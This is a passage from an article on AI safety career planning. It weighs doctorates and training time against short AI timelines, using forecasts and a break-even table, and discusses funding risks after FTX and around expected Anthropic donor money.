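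Todd gives reasons to expect some effects to go the other way. When AI does part of a job, the rest can become more valuable, and engineers who review agents' code say they are busier. AI can also let less experienced people do work that used to take ten years' practice. He still expects many organisations to employ fewer juniors and more managers of agents, at least in the short term. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents now handle troubleshooting that staff used to bring to office hours. If agents answer newcomers' routine questions, senior researchers may have time to supervise more people.

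This weakens some older advice. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply immediately to help with experiments, and recommends a doctorate from a leading machine-learning programme to people who could become research leads. Employers expect to need fewer people to help with experiments and more who can lead research, which takes years to prepare for. An applicant who can't wait that long could at least choose a project that shows judgement, such as checking a surprising result and explaining why the agent's first analysis was wrong.

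### Short forecasts and years of training

A doctorate takes three to six years, and some forecasters doubt there is that much time. Todd said in May 2026 that people with good forecasting records had told him there was a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60%.

Todd plans around three possibilities: general-purpose AI around 2028 to 2030, a slower version in which automated research arrives in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. Early work may count for more if AI comes soon, because few people will have prepared. But a new graduate can do little in three years, while someone with ten years in government might help 10 or 100 times as much. He concludes that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. He thinks established professionals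 have more reason to focus on the next few years.

A simple calculation shows how much training has to achieve. Suppose someone has 3, 8 or 30 years in which their work could matter, and all three are equally likely:

| Time available | Useful years if they start now | After one year of training | After a five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 years | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 years | 30 | 29 | 25 |
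| Average | 13.7 | 12.7 | 9.3 |

A year of training is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 8% more productive, while a doctorate has to make them at least 46% more productive. If each year counts ten times as much in the three-year case, the thresholds rise to 21% and about 143%. The calculation undervalues doctorates, since students often produce useful research before they graduate. It also assumes that the person could start working now instead of training, but someone with 20 rejections might otherwise spend another year applying.

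80,000 Hours' advice has changed in a similar direction. In 2015 it recommended doctorates, think tanks and the civil service as ways of building expertise for several causes. Todd recalls that it also made a small call for people to work on AI around then, though he thought he could do more good by building the EA movement. The organisation shifted its focus towards AI in 2025, and acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Todd now sees a case for much more urgency than ten years ago, and thinks people can sometimes change careers within months. But the advice for those who get no offers is still to spend a year or two building skills. Someone who took only the three-year case seriously might never have time to use them.

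### Deciding before the money arrives

People often cite FTX's collapse as a reason not to plan a career around a donor's promises. One EA Forum commenter recalled that many people left well-paid jobs that had funded their donations to start AI safety organisations with the new money. Within months the money was gone, and more people were competing for roughly the same funding as before. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly decisions that were hard to reverse, and in spring 2026 advised against doing the same in the hope that Anthropic would go public.

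The listing has since happened, but most of the promised money still isn't available to pay anyone's salary, so the warning still applies.

The campaigner for more grantmakers drew the opposite conclusion from the expected windfall. She argued that if new donors can't find good advice and projects soon after they get their money, they may leave it in donor-advised funds for years. Grantmakers and research managers take time to train, so some people have to start before the money arrives. She had an interest in saying so, but Coefficient Giving is expanding in 2026 partly for the same reason.

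Both can be right, because different people can bear the risk. When Coefficient Giving pays an organisation to hire early, the new employee gets a salary whether or not Anthropic's staff donate. Someone who resigns to wait for grants from those donors pays for the delay themselves. A jobseeker can ask an employer how many months of salaries it has in the bank and how much of its budget comes from one donor. An engineer who wants to try independent research can ask for six months' unpaid leave before resigning.
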